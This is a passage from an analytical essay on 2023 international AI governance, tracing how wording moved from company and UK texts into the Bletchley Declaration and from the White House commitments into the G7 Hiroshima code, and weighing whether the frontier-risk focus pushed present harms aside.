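British officials used both definitions within weeks of each other. The announcement of the taskforce's new name repeated the danger-based wording of the Centre's post. For the summit, the government instead defined frontier AI by how a model compares with the most advanced existing ones. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, gives a 25-word definition that shares 18 words with the Forum's, though in a different order. The most useful change was from "exceed" to "match or exceed", which extended the definition to the strongest models already on the market.

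Some of the remaining words were in wide use. "Highly capable" appears in the July paper and "general purpose AI" in the March white paper. The European Parliament had also added references to general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act in June.

The evidence of copying is stronger here than for the phrases that AI documents share through the OECD Principles. The resemblance is close, the companies published first, and the UK Government acknowledges in the introduction that its definition "builds on a number of existing definitions" from civil society and companies, though it doesn't say which ones.

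The introduction also does not explain why the definition is based on how advanced a model is relative to others rather than on how dangerous it is. One possible reason is that a sceptical delegation could accept this definition more easily, since a government can agree that some models are more advanced than others without agreeing that any of them is dangerous.

The drawback of this definition is that it is vague. If one model leads in programming and another in biology, whether either "matches" the most advanced models depends on which abilities count and how someone measures them, and the definition specifies neither. The British introduction included a promise of further work to identify where the frontier lay. The European Union later chose a numerical threshold. According to Ritchie and colleagues, models were initially presumed to pose systemic risk under its AI Act if their training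 took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful exceeded at the time.

### From the introduction to the Declaration

Formal preparations began in early September, when Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened talks with other countries and leading AI companies. Black had previously served as Britain's G7 and G20 sherpa, the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit, and as a senior Brexit negotiator, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*.

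The UK Government told participants in the introduction that it would discuss its understanding of frontier AI with them. It limited the summit to about a hundred people and two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and left harms such as bias to other forums. The web version of the introduction is marked as updated on 31 October, so some of its wording may be later than September, but it still describes October events as upcoming. Other British papers used the same definition, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a law firm's note on the October documents, quotes it almost word for word.

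The table sets the British wording beside the sentence in the Declaration that defines the frontier.

| Element | Summit introduction | Bletchley Declaration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "We understand frontier AI to be" | "the 'frontier' of AI, understood as being" | Kept, with new grammar |
| Kind of model | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" | Kept |
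| Foundation models | "most often foundation models" (glossary only) | "including foundation models" | Moved into the main definition and loosened |
| Range of tasks | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "could perform a wide variety of tasks" | "Can" became "could" |
| Threshold | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models" | Kept |
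| Narrow AI | "specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities" (separate sentence) | "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" | Moved into the same sentence, without "dangerous" |

The Bletchley Declaration keeps 23 of the 25 words in the British definition, in the same order. The two that changed are "can", which became "could", and a linking "and". Both longer insertions also have a British source, because the introduction already mentioned foundation models in its glossary and narrow AI in its account of the summit's scope. The negotiators added no test of their own for what counts as frontier AI.

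The Declaration made the scope less clear by moving the mention of narrow AI, which means single-purpose systems such as a program that designs proteins. In the introduction, the government's concern covers frontier AI and, in some cases, dangerous narrow systems. The Declaration puts narrow systems between dashes in the middle of the definition, so a reader can take them as part of the frontier or as a separate source of risk. A country worried about biological design tools could adopt the first reading, and a company that builds them could adopt the second.

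### What the negotiators softened

A leaked draft shows an intermediate stage. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported for Bloomberg on a communiqué dated 16 October that had gone out to participants. Officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October. The quoted passages differ from the final text in several ways.

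| Passage | Draft of 16 October | Final Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of that harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Weight of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise" from them | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
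| The strongest capabilities or systems | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Ways to evaluate models | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| How people should develop and use AI | "must be" safe and human-centric | "should be" safe and human-centric |

The negotiators kept "catastrophic", which was the word Sunak most wanted if the Bloomberg headline is right, but removed "dangerous". That word occurs in four of the draft passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote, and nowhere in the final text. "Dangerous capabilities" had been the central idea of the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The negotiations therefore removed the researchers' key term but left the companies' test, which was how a model ranks against others, almost unchanged.

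The change on control affects substance as well as tone. The draft describes AI systems that might try to gain influence for themselves, a specific and disputed prediction. The final wording covers any failure of a system to do what people intended, including ordinary failures. A government that thought the draft's prediction was science fiction could still sign the final wording. The replacement is close to the British introduction, which had defined loss of control in terms of systems "aligned with our values and intentions". Britain may have reused language it had already published, or another delegation may have pointed to it.

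The published texts don't show who asked for any of these edits. According to the reporters, the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and it wanted the result to fit the EU's own AI legislation. The request for a collaboration process closely matches the second of the five summit objectives in the British introduction. So by mid-October, either the Commission had adopted the British wording or someone had used that wording to summarise the Commission's position.

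The second wish may explain why the Declaration twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". But that phrase would have suited many delegations, including those with no AI law, and it could have been in the draft from the start, since Bloomberg quoted only parts of the text.

The Declaration's wording on regulation also resembles earlier British policy. The text published by the UK government asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulatory approach. In March, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had used the same two adjectives to describe the white paper's framework. Britain seems to have brought its older domestic policy into the text along with its newer interest in frontier AI, although many other governments would also have gladly endorsed innovation.

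Most of the bargaining apparently took place before anyone arrived at Bletchley Park. The UK Government (2023) announced the agreement on 1 November, while the first day's talks were still going on. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended that day, contrasts the event with summits where tired leaders argue over a text until four in the morning. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin describes a "polite but fundamental disagreement" at the meeting over what the dangers were. The participants could disagree about that because officials had already settled the wording. With little time and one draft in circulation, delegations changed adjectives and verbs but apparently did not replace the draft's subject, as Tallberg's theory of chairs would predict.

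The best-known British document of the period, the discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, probably had less effect on the wording. It was published on 25 October, nine days after the draft and on the day officials hoped to finish, so it could have shaped the draft only if officials shared early versions privately. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Government's later response to the white paper consultation, says that this and related reports "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on assessing the science of AI safety. But before the paper was published, Britain had already proposed an annual report on the state of the science in a document that accompanied the draft.

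### Companies, researchers or a government?

In October, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" (quoted in Making Science Public). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI, asked for evidence. The first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI.

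Stilgoe was wrong about the origin of the phrase. It was in print by 2018, and the July paper came from a mixed group. The broader charge has more support. Company heads discussed existential risk with Sunak before there was a summit and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, encouraged him to lead one. Four companies then published a definition based on how a model ranks against others, which British officials adapted. After the summit, the government told the UK Parliament that it had worked with leading developers in the preceding months and encouraged them to publish their safety policies.

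It is harder to say whether the companies gained from this. Martin mentions the suspicion that large firms want regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. A narrow definition could instead disadvantage large firms, since it places the heaviest duties on the few that build the strongest models. Ritchie and colleagues present this as part of the definition's appeal, because governments could leave most AI companies alone, but they also report the counter-argument that such regulation would concentrate power. The Declaration gives frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it creates no licence or other barrier that would protect them from competitors.

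Companies and researchers did not form a single lobby. Hogarth had called for a pause in training the largest models, which would have cost the leading firms money, and had argued that regulation might be warranted, whereas the Frontier Model Forum offered voluntary good practice. The researchers' role resembles the sequence that Haas described for expert communities, including the move into government posts: Hogarth ran the taskforce, and Yoshua Bengio joined it. But Haas's experts share a view of the problem, and Martin's account suggests that the wider field did not. At Bletchley, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was among those who thought the risks fairly mild.

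Defenders of the British claim reply that no company or research institute could have gathered 28 governments. The Forum's definition governed who could join an industry group. States agreed to it only after one of them put it in a draft and invited others to sign. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) similarly compares Britain with the European Union, whose market's pull on foreign firms is known as the Brussels effect. It argues that a "London effect" would have to rest at first on Britain's power to convene and set an example.

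The invitation to China is the best evidence for this reply. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that former prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to withdraw it and work with allies. Sunak answered that a serious strategy had at least to try to engage every leading AI power. According to Ritchie and colleagues, his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and it was unclear whether Beijing would accept. Martin presumes that Sunak also obtained American consent. A company could not have made those decisions or that trade-off with an ally.

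This case also suggests that countries without the largest markets can shape international rules. Britain had less influence over AI firms than the United States, a smaller market than the European Union and a much smaller economy than China. Its advantages were that it hosted the summit, issued the invitations and drafted the declaration. Still, the United States and China could each have wrecked the declaration by staying away, so Britain could include only what both would tolerate. The removal of "dangerous" may reflect that limit.

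The reply shows that the wording needed a government to bring it into an international text, but not that the government invented the wording or even the idea of the summit. In Young's terms, researchers and companies supplied much of the intellectual leadership, and British officials supplied the entrepreneurial leadership. Britain still made a national first move in the sense relevant to tracing influence, because delegations had the British introduction, not the Forum's announcement, before them as the host's position.

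The G7 code of conduct is a rough comparison, because governments wrote it after the same public debate and with the same companies in mind. Under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 governments addressed the code to developers of "advanced AI systems". The Bletchley Declaration, which they signed under Britain's chairmanship, referred to "frontier" AI instead. The G7 had begun drafting earlier, so its officials may have settled their terms before the British ones were available. But if the companies' vocabulary had been spreading on its own, one would have expected it to appear in the G7 code's title.

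## Did the Bletchley framing push present harms aside?

The British definition of frontier AI determined which models the summit at Bletchley Park would discuss. The government also limited the discussion to two dangers, misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums and to each country's own policies. More than a hundred organisations and individuals objected before the summit opened. On its first day, the American vice president called for a wider view of AI safety in a speech in London.

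### Two risks at the summit, the rest elsewhere

In its introduction for participants, the UK Government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. By that definition, it is a safety failure when screening software wrongly rejects a tenant. The government then narrowed the summit to misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

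The UK government's main argument was that other bodies already dealt with the wider risks. When the government (2023) set out the summit's aims on 4 September, it listed work at the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20. It thought such international processes, together with national policy such as its own white paper, were the best places to deal with bias, misinformation and automation. Frontier risks were newer and, in its view, urgently needed an international conversation. A two-day meeting of about a hundred people also had to be selective. The government said it did not mean to minimise the wider risks.

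Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security and that nobody should rely on AI developers "marking their own homework". He also told people not to lose sleep over the most extreme danger, humanity losing control of AI, which some experts thought would never happen. His case for acting was that even an unlikely danger can deserve a response if its consequences would be bad enough.

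This division of labour works only if the other forums take up the issues left to them. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from an American think tank, lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that had no seat in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. If those three bodies took up biased lending software, for example, Kenya would not take part in the discussions, although it could still raise the subject at the UN.

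The domestic half of the arrangement also had gaps, since ministers were in no hurry to legislate. *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises the committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more about near-term security and societal risks. It also wanted more effort to exploit AI's opportunities, so it only partly shared the campaigners' complaint. By May 2024 its chair, Baroness Stowell, was calling the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

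British officials knew about these harms but chose to leave them out of the summit's focus. Their October 2023 discussion paper covered societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

### What the Declaration recognises and what it plans

The governments at Bletchley wrote about present harms in the Declaration before turning to frontier AI. They observe that AI is already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They list human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention, call all of these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

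The difference lies in what the governments say they will do next.

| | Everyday harms | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| How serious | "critically important" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible |
| Where governments will cooperate | Existing forums and other initiatives | The same, "including future international AI Safety Summits" |
| Planned work | None listed | Shared evidence on the risks, national safety policies, testing tools and a research network |

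The Bletchley Declaration uses almost identical wording about where to cooperate on frontier risk and everyday harms, except that it mentions future summits only for frontier risk. It also sets out "our agenda for addressing frontier AI risk" but has no similar agenda for everyday harms.

Recognizing a problem requires little of a government. An agenda has more effect, because officials use it to prepare for the next meeting and other governments can ask about the items on it. If a country had built no capacity to test frontier models by the following summit, the host would have an obvious reason to ask about it, but nothing on the agenda would prompt a question if the country had done nothing about discriminatory hiring software. The concrete results of Bletchley followed the agenda closely: a scientific report on frontier AI, a plan for testing the next generation of models, and a British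 institute to help test them.

Recognition still had some value to governments that wanted a broader discussion. They could quote the passage on everyday harms at later summits, and when new hosts changed the theme, they contradicted nothing they had signed.

The Declaration also gave some present harms more prominence than others. Disinformation appears in the paragraph on frontier risk, the agenda's subject, as something that frontier systems may amplify. The Declaration does not mention job losses. It refers to employment only as a field where AI is in use, although the British introduction had mentioned mass automation. The most prominent present harm was therefore one that governments could link to the most advanced models.

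### The vice president and the uninvited

Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy on the afternoon of 1 November. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She then described people whom AI was already hurting, including an older man who lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked of the older man. She proposed that AI safety should mean dealing with "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

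Harris was competing over the meaning of "AI safety", a term that the British government had admitted had no agreed definition. She did not object to holding a summit, and attended it the next day. But she said that the United States intended its domestic AI policies to "serve as a model for global policy", a bid by a much larger power than Britain to set the terms. She also announced an American AI safety institute and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for work on issues such as workers' rights and discrimination.

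Harris's speech came too late to alter the Declaration, because officials had already settled the wording. The United States still signed it, although its agenda was narrower than the one she was asking for. American negotiators may already have helped to add the passage on everyday harms, but the published documents do not show who asked for it.

Two days earlier, campaigners had made a sharper complaint in an open letter to Sunak, presented in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla. They called the summit a "closed door event" that gave too much attention to remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harms were being fired by an algorithm, unfair profiling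 for a loan, and predictive policing. They argued that dealing with these problems would also lay the foundations for managing future risks.

The letter's organisers spoke at a separate AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October. Most of the civil society organisations in London for the summit were not invited to it, and CSIS reports that they gathered at the British Library instead.

Some of the criticism concerned the British state's own use of AI. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the letter's organisers, said that government bodies were already using the technology in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. Amnesty International UK pointed out that only a week earlier Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters as one of the technology's advantages. Unlike rules on frontier models, which would have applied to a few mostly American companies,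 rules on present harms would therefore have applied to the host's own welfare system.

A few critics did take part in the summit. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), civil society participants jointly urged governments to regulate well-established harms instead of concentrating narrowly on frontier models. Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, according to the institute's *Global leaders commit to pre deployment AI safety testing*. She praised the plan for testing models before release. But in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) also warned the leaders and executives present that a handful of private companies were gaining still more power over the economy, a separate problem that neither better safety tests nor less biased software would solve.

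### The session on society

The summit's first day had eight roundtables, four of them about risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries of the roundtables, agreed with their chairs. Three of the risk sessions dealt with misuse, sudden advances in capability, and loss of control. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the fourth, which covered crime, elections and inequality.

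Schaake's group concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Like Harris, its members used "existential", the word most closely associated with extinction, to describe present threats to society. By contrast, members of the session on loss of control found that current models posed no existential risk, but they could not rule one out for future systems. Schaake's group asked governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI, and to include social effects when they evaluate models.

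Even this session was about the integration of *frontier* AI into society. Facial recognition and the software that handles insurance claims are mostly narrow systems, so many of the harms that Harris and the campaigners described fell outside the session's title. The British scope had excluded them by both the kind of harm and the kind of technology.

The participants did not simply accept the host's priorities. The UK government's chair's summary reports that they disagreed about which risks should come first, but agreed that work on frontier risk did not exclude work on existing harms. They wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risk. The summary also lists more ambitious ideas for later summits. Of the eight, the first six concern the safety, testing and release of models, the seventh concerns election interference, and the last concerns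 a fair distribution of AI's benefits and harms.

### The distraction argument

The strongest argument that frontier risk crowds out present harms is about how governments work. Ministers have little time, and few officials understand AI. If a summit is about the most capable models, those officials will spend their time on laboratories and tests. The companies that build the models become indispensable because they control access to them, while a trade union with evidence about automated dismissals has little to contribute. Companies may also prefer to discuss systems they have not built yet rather than their liability for the ones they already sell. Present harms can therefore get less attention without anyone arguing that they are unimportant.

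The need for consensus may strengthen the effect. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray (2023) suggest that vague long-term risks may unite 27 countries more easily than divisive problems such as election disinformation and copyright. If they are right, a host that needs every government's signature has a reason to focus on frontier risks even if it is equally worried about present harms.

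Other critics focus on who sets the agenda. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and objected that such talk let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues complain that testing and unforeseen advances "took up much of the oxygen" at the British summit, at the expense of questions about who controls the technology and who benefits. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories about AI's future can narrow the policies that governments consider. Their evidence is a close reading of three manifestos, which shows what the manifesto writers wanted but cannot show that the manifestos caused officials to change course.

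*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out and tests each premise of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. In the paper's version, such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment, helping executives dominate policy discussions, letting companies steer public debate towards future dangers, and leading politicians to legislate for the future.

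Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone worried about AI, and in industries such as tobacco they usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. They also doubt that attention is fixed, because concern about one danger from AI can make people look for others.

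Events around Bletchley fit that last point reasonably well. The summit gave campaigners an occasion for their letter and Harris an audience for her speech. Many people who worry about frontier risk also want action on present harms. The risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, welcomed the Declaration but insisted in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms".

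Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. A government worried about bias might pay for cleaner training data, which may do nothing to control a very capable system. They also accept that the British summit emphasised existential risk, but think this was to be expected of an international meeting, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a side in this dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

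The climate comparison works well for some present harms. A British court or regulator can deal with a British employer's hiring software without help from Brazil. It works less well for disinformation, which crosses borders easily, or for surveillance systems that one country's firms sell to another country's police. Most of the other replies are about public debate and legislation, so they do little to answer the narrower complaint that this summit pushed present harms aside.

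### The survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. The first group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat. The second read about immediate harms such as bias, the third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and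 how great their impact would be. Not every study used all three measures.

The catastrophic headlines mostly did not lower these readers' concern about immediate harms, although the distraction argument implies they should have. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first study and showed no clear change in the third. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

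One result went the other way. In the second study, the catastrophic headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Some effects will look real by chance when many hypotheses are tested, as they were here. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third study found no such fall, but its participants were all American, while half of those in the second were British, so it does not rule out an effect among British readers.

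The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. Other research suggests that present harms hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy organisations, found in tests that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised people's concern about AI. They argue that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public for long.

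These results don't show how governments set their agendas. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but governments have to divide a limited number of summit sessions, invitations and ministry experts between the two. The participants were also members of the public who read a few headlines once, with no companies lobbying them and no declaration to negotiate. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes was careful to say that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

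The findings may even support the critics on one point. If most people worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, the British government was not following public opinion when it put frontier risk first. It was more likely responding to the company heads and researchers who had pressed Sunak on the subject.

A direct test would compare the staff, money and meeting time that governments gave to present harms before and after they took up frontier risk, ideally alongside the same figures for similar governments that did not take it up. The records from Bletchley cover only part of that comparison. Frontier risk took three of the four risk sessions and nearly all of the concrete follow-up, so present harms clearly came second there. But the Council of Europe was still negotiating its treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7 was planning projects on disinformation and elections,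 so it is hard to argue that Bletchley pushed present harms out of international politics. It did keep them off the main agenda of the one new forum where the United States, China and several African governments were discussing AI safety together.

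## Whose policies shaped the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct?

Much of the Hiroshima code of conduct came from an American text. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. All eight have a counterpart among the code's eleven actions, and some sentences are nearly identical. The G7 governments then widened the text to cover copyright, disinformation and democratic values. Japan chaired the negotiations, but its influence is easier to see in the code's later history than in its wording.

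### From May to October

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and raised generative AI early. The G7's digital ministers discussed it at the end of April, three weeks before the leaders met in Hiroshima, and one participant told Asia News Network (2023) that the discussions were "very intense". Much of the worry at the time was that outsiders didn't know what data companies had used to train systems such as ChatGPT, and that using it might breach copyright or privacy. The working group that the leaders asked for in May was to tackle issues from copyright to disinformation, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

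A separate transatlantic plan appeared within days, when American and European ministers met in Sweden on 31 May for their Trade and Technology Council. The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reported that Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, promised a draft code of conduct within weeks to provide safeguards while legislators worked on new laws. Her suggestions for the code included watermarking and external audits, according to Information Age's *EU/US global AI code of conduct ‘within weeks’*. The Commission later traced its work on the G7 code to this meeting.

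The OECD sent the G7 governments a questionnaire about the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports their views from the first half of 2023, which give some idea of what they cared about before the White House published its commitments. In their statement of 7 September, the G7 digital ministers (2023) summarised the main concerns, from transparency and disinformation to security and safety, without ranking them. The summary does not mention biological weapons or models that copy themselves, although "security and safety" is broad enough to include both.

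The ministers published ten draft principles in the same statement. The list had grown to eleven by 13 October, when the European Commission opened a public survey on it. The law firm Wiggin explained that the answers would inform the EU's position in the remaining negotiations. The leaders released the finished code seventeen days after the survey opened.

### The eight American commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the companies' promises in full. They agreed to *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. They also promised to protect *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other promises were to share information, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish reports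 on each major model, research social risks, and use AI for problems such as climate change.

The table matches these commitments with the actions in the final code.

| Action in the G7 code | White House commitment | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for risks and reduce them | 1. Red-teaming | The same five risks, plus two more; testing continues after release |
| 2. Deal with flaws and misuse after release | 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | Monitoring for incidents and misuse added |
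| 3. Report on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 6. Public reports | Risks to human rights added |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Information sharing | Incident reports added; an American standard removed |
| 5. Publish policies on governance and risk | None | New by September |
| 6. Secure systems against theft and intrusion | 3. Protection of model weights | Physical security added |
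| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5. Watermarks or similar marks | No longer limited to sound and images, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 8. Research ways to reduce risks | 7. Research on social risks | Disinformation, democratic values and intellectual property added |
| 9. Use AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8. The same | Cancer and cyber threats give way to global health and education |
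| 10. Develop international technical standards | No separate commitment | New by September |
| 11. Manage training data; protect personal data and intellectual property | None | New by October |

The code's wording is much better evidence of influence than its subject matter, since any government worried about AI in 2023 might have asked for testing and transparency. In the first commitment, the companies promised to give significant attention to five risks: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems; self-replication; and social harms such as bias. The code lists the same five in the same order, then adds two more.

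The G7 kept 37 of the 38 words in the American passage on cyber capabilities, including the caveat that such capabilities may have useful defensive applications. It changed "aid" to "enable" and added "offensive" at the start. The two texts also share a run of twenty words about detecting insider threats and most of the sentence on what information a watermark should carry.

The G7 code also retains traces of its origin as a pledge. The drafters offered it as voluntary guidance, which nobody had yet agreed to follow. But in the first action, "organizations commit" to pay attention to the listed risks, and "organizations making these commitments" should also try to advance research. This wording suits a document that companies have signed. The corresponding American sentence is about what "companies making this commitment" will do.

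The White House had also announced its plans for the text, promising in the July document to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". On 12 September, five days after the G7 ministers published their draft principles, the White House announced that eight more companies had joined the commitments, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), again describes the commitments as complementing Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process.

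At least one company that had made the July commitments, the chatbot developer Inflection AI, welcomed the code because it "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* presents this as a way to make the same terms apply globally.

None of this proves that American officials wrote the G7's drafts. The twenty governments that the White House consulted before July included all six of the other G7 countries, so some phrases in the American text may have come from them. The companies presumably influenced their own promises too. If officials wrote the transatlantic draft that Vestager promised in May, both documents could have borrowed from it. Still, the White House was the first government to publish these sentences, and the G7 ministers' draft followed only seven weeks later. The OECD Principles don't appear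 to be a comparable source, since they don't cover self-replication or model weights.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the code closely fits the members' existing policies. This probably helps to explain why the negotiations went quickly, but having similar policies does not lead members to write identical sentences.

### What the negotiators added and removed

The word "frontier" appears five times in the American commitments and never in the G7 code. Where the companies had promised to share standards for "frontier AI safety", the G7 wrote about the safety, security and trustworthiness of "advanced AI systems". The G7's negotiators apparently had an American text that used "frontier" and chose another word, so the difference in vocabulary between Hiroshima and Bletchley didn't arise simply because the G7 started too early to know the term.

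The G7 also widened the scope by dropping a threshold in the White House commitments. Where those commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), drafted in October, offered guidance to developers and users of advanced AI systems "such as foundation models and generative AI". By 30 October the wording had become "the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models". This again singled out a small group of top systems, but without the British and American term "frontier". Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the G7 avoided a rigid definition so that the code could adapt as the technology changed.

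The G7 negotiators and the companies had different concerns about intellectual property. The White House commitments use the phrase only for the developers' own property, with companies promising to guard unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". The G7 code kept the protection for trade secrets but also, in one sentence, asked developers to respect other people's rights, including copyright in the material they use.

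The commitments also do not mention disinformation, democracy or human rights. The G7 added threats to democratic values, for example from disinformation, to the list of risks that developers should test for. The last risk on the list is a chain reaction whose effects could reach an entire city or community. The G7 also added nuclear weapons to the American list of weapon risks, and it added the possibility that models might train other models. The negotiators therefore expanded the coverage of both frontier risks and present harms.

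All the concerns in the ministers' September summary appear somewhere in the final code. Transparency and security each have their own action. But privacy and intellectual property, which governments had discussed since the spring, share the last action, in four short sentences. Organisations "are encouraged" to manage data quality and to respect copyright. The G7 called much more directly for testing and security, where it could work from detailed American text. An early draft may have mattered most by providing a page of ready wording on some subjects, while the wording on others had to be written from scratch.

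At least two late changes weakened the text. Wiggin's summary of the October draft describes the eleventh principle as covering "data input controls and audits", but the final version refers to "measures and protections". In September, the title of the research principle included "environmental" risks. By the end of October, "security" had replaced "environmental" in the title, and environmental impacts had moved to the explanation below it. The published documents don't show who asked for either change.

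### The European contribution

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the finished code reflected EU values. The Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) adds that the EU developed the principles jointly with the other members. The European Parliament and EU governments were still negotiating the AI Act at the time.

Some of the code's language is recognisably European. The American commitments refer to the "release" of a model, but the code's first two actions refer to "placement on the market", a standard term in EU product law. The AI Act's rules similarly cover systems "placed on the market or put into service". The ministers had already used the phrase in their September draft. The code also refers repeatedly to a *risk-based approach*, in which duties increase with the danger. This fits the Act's structure, although the idea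 is common in other countries' policies.

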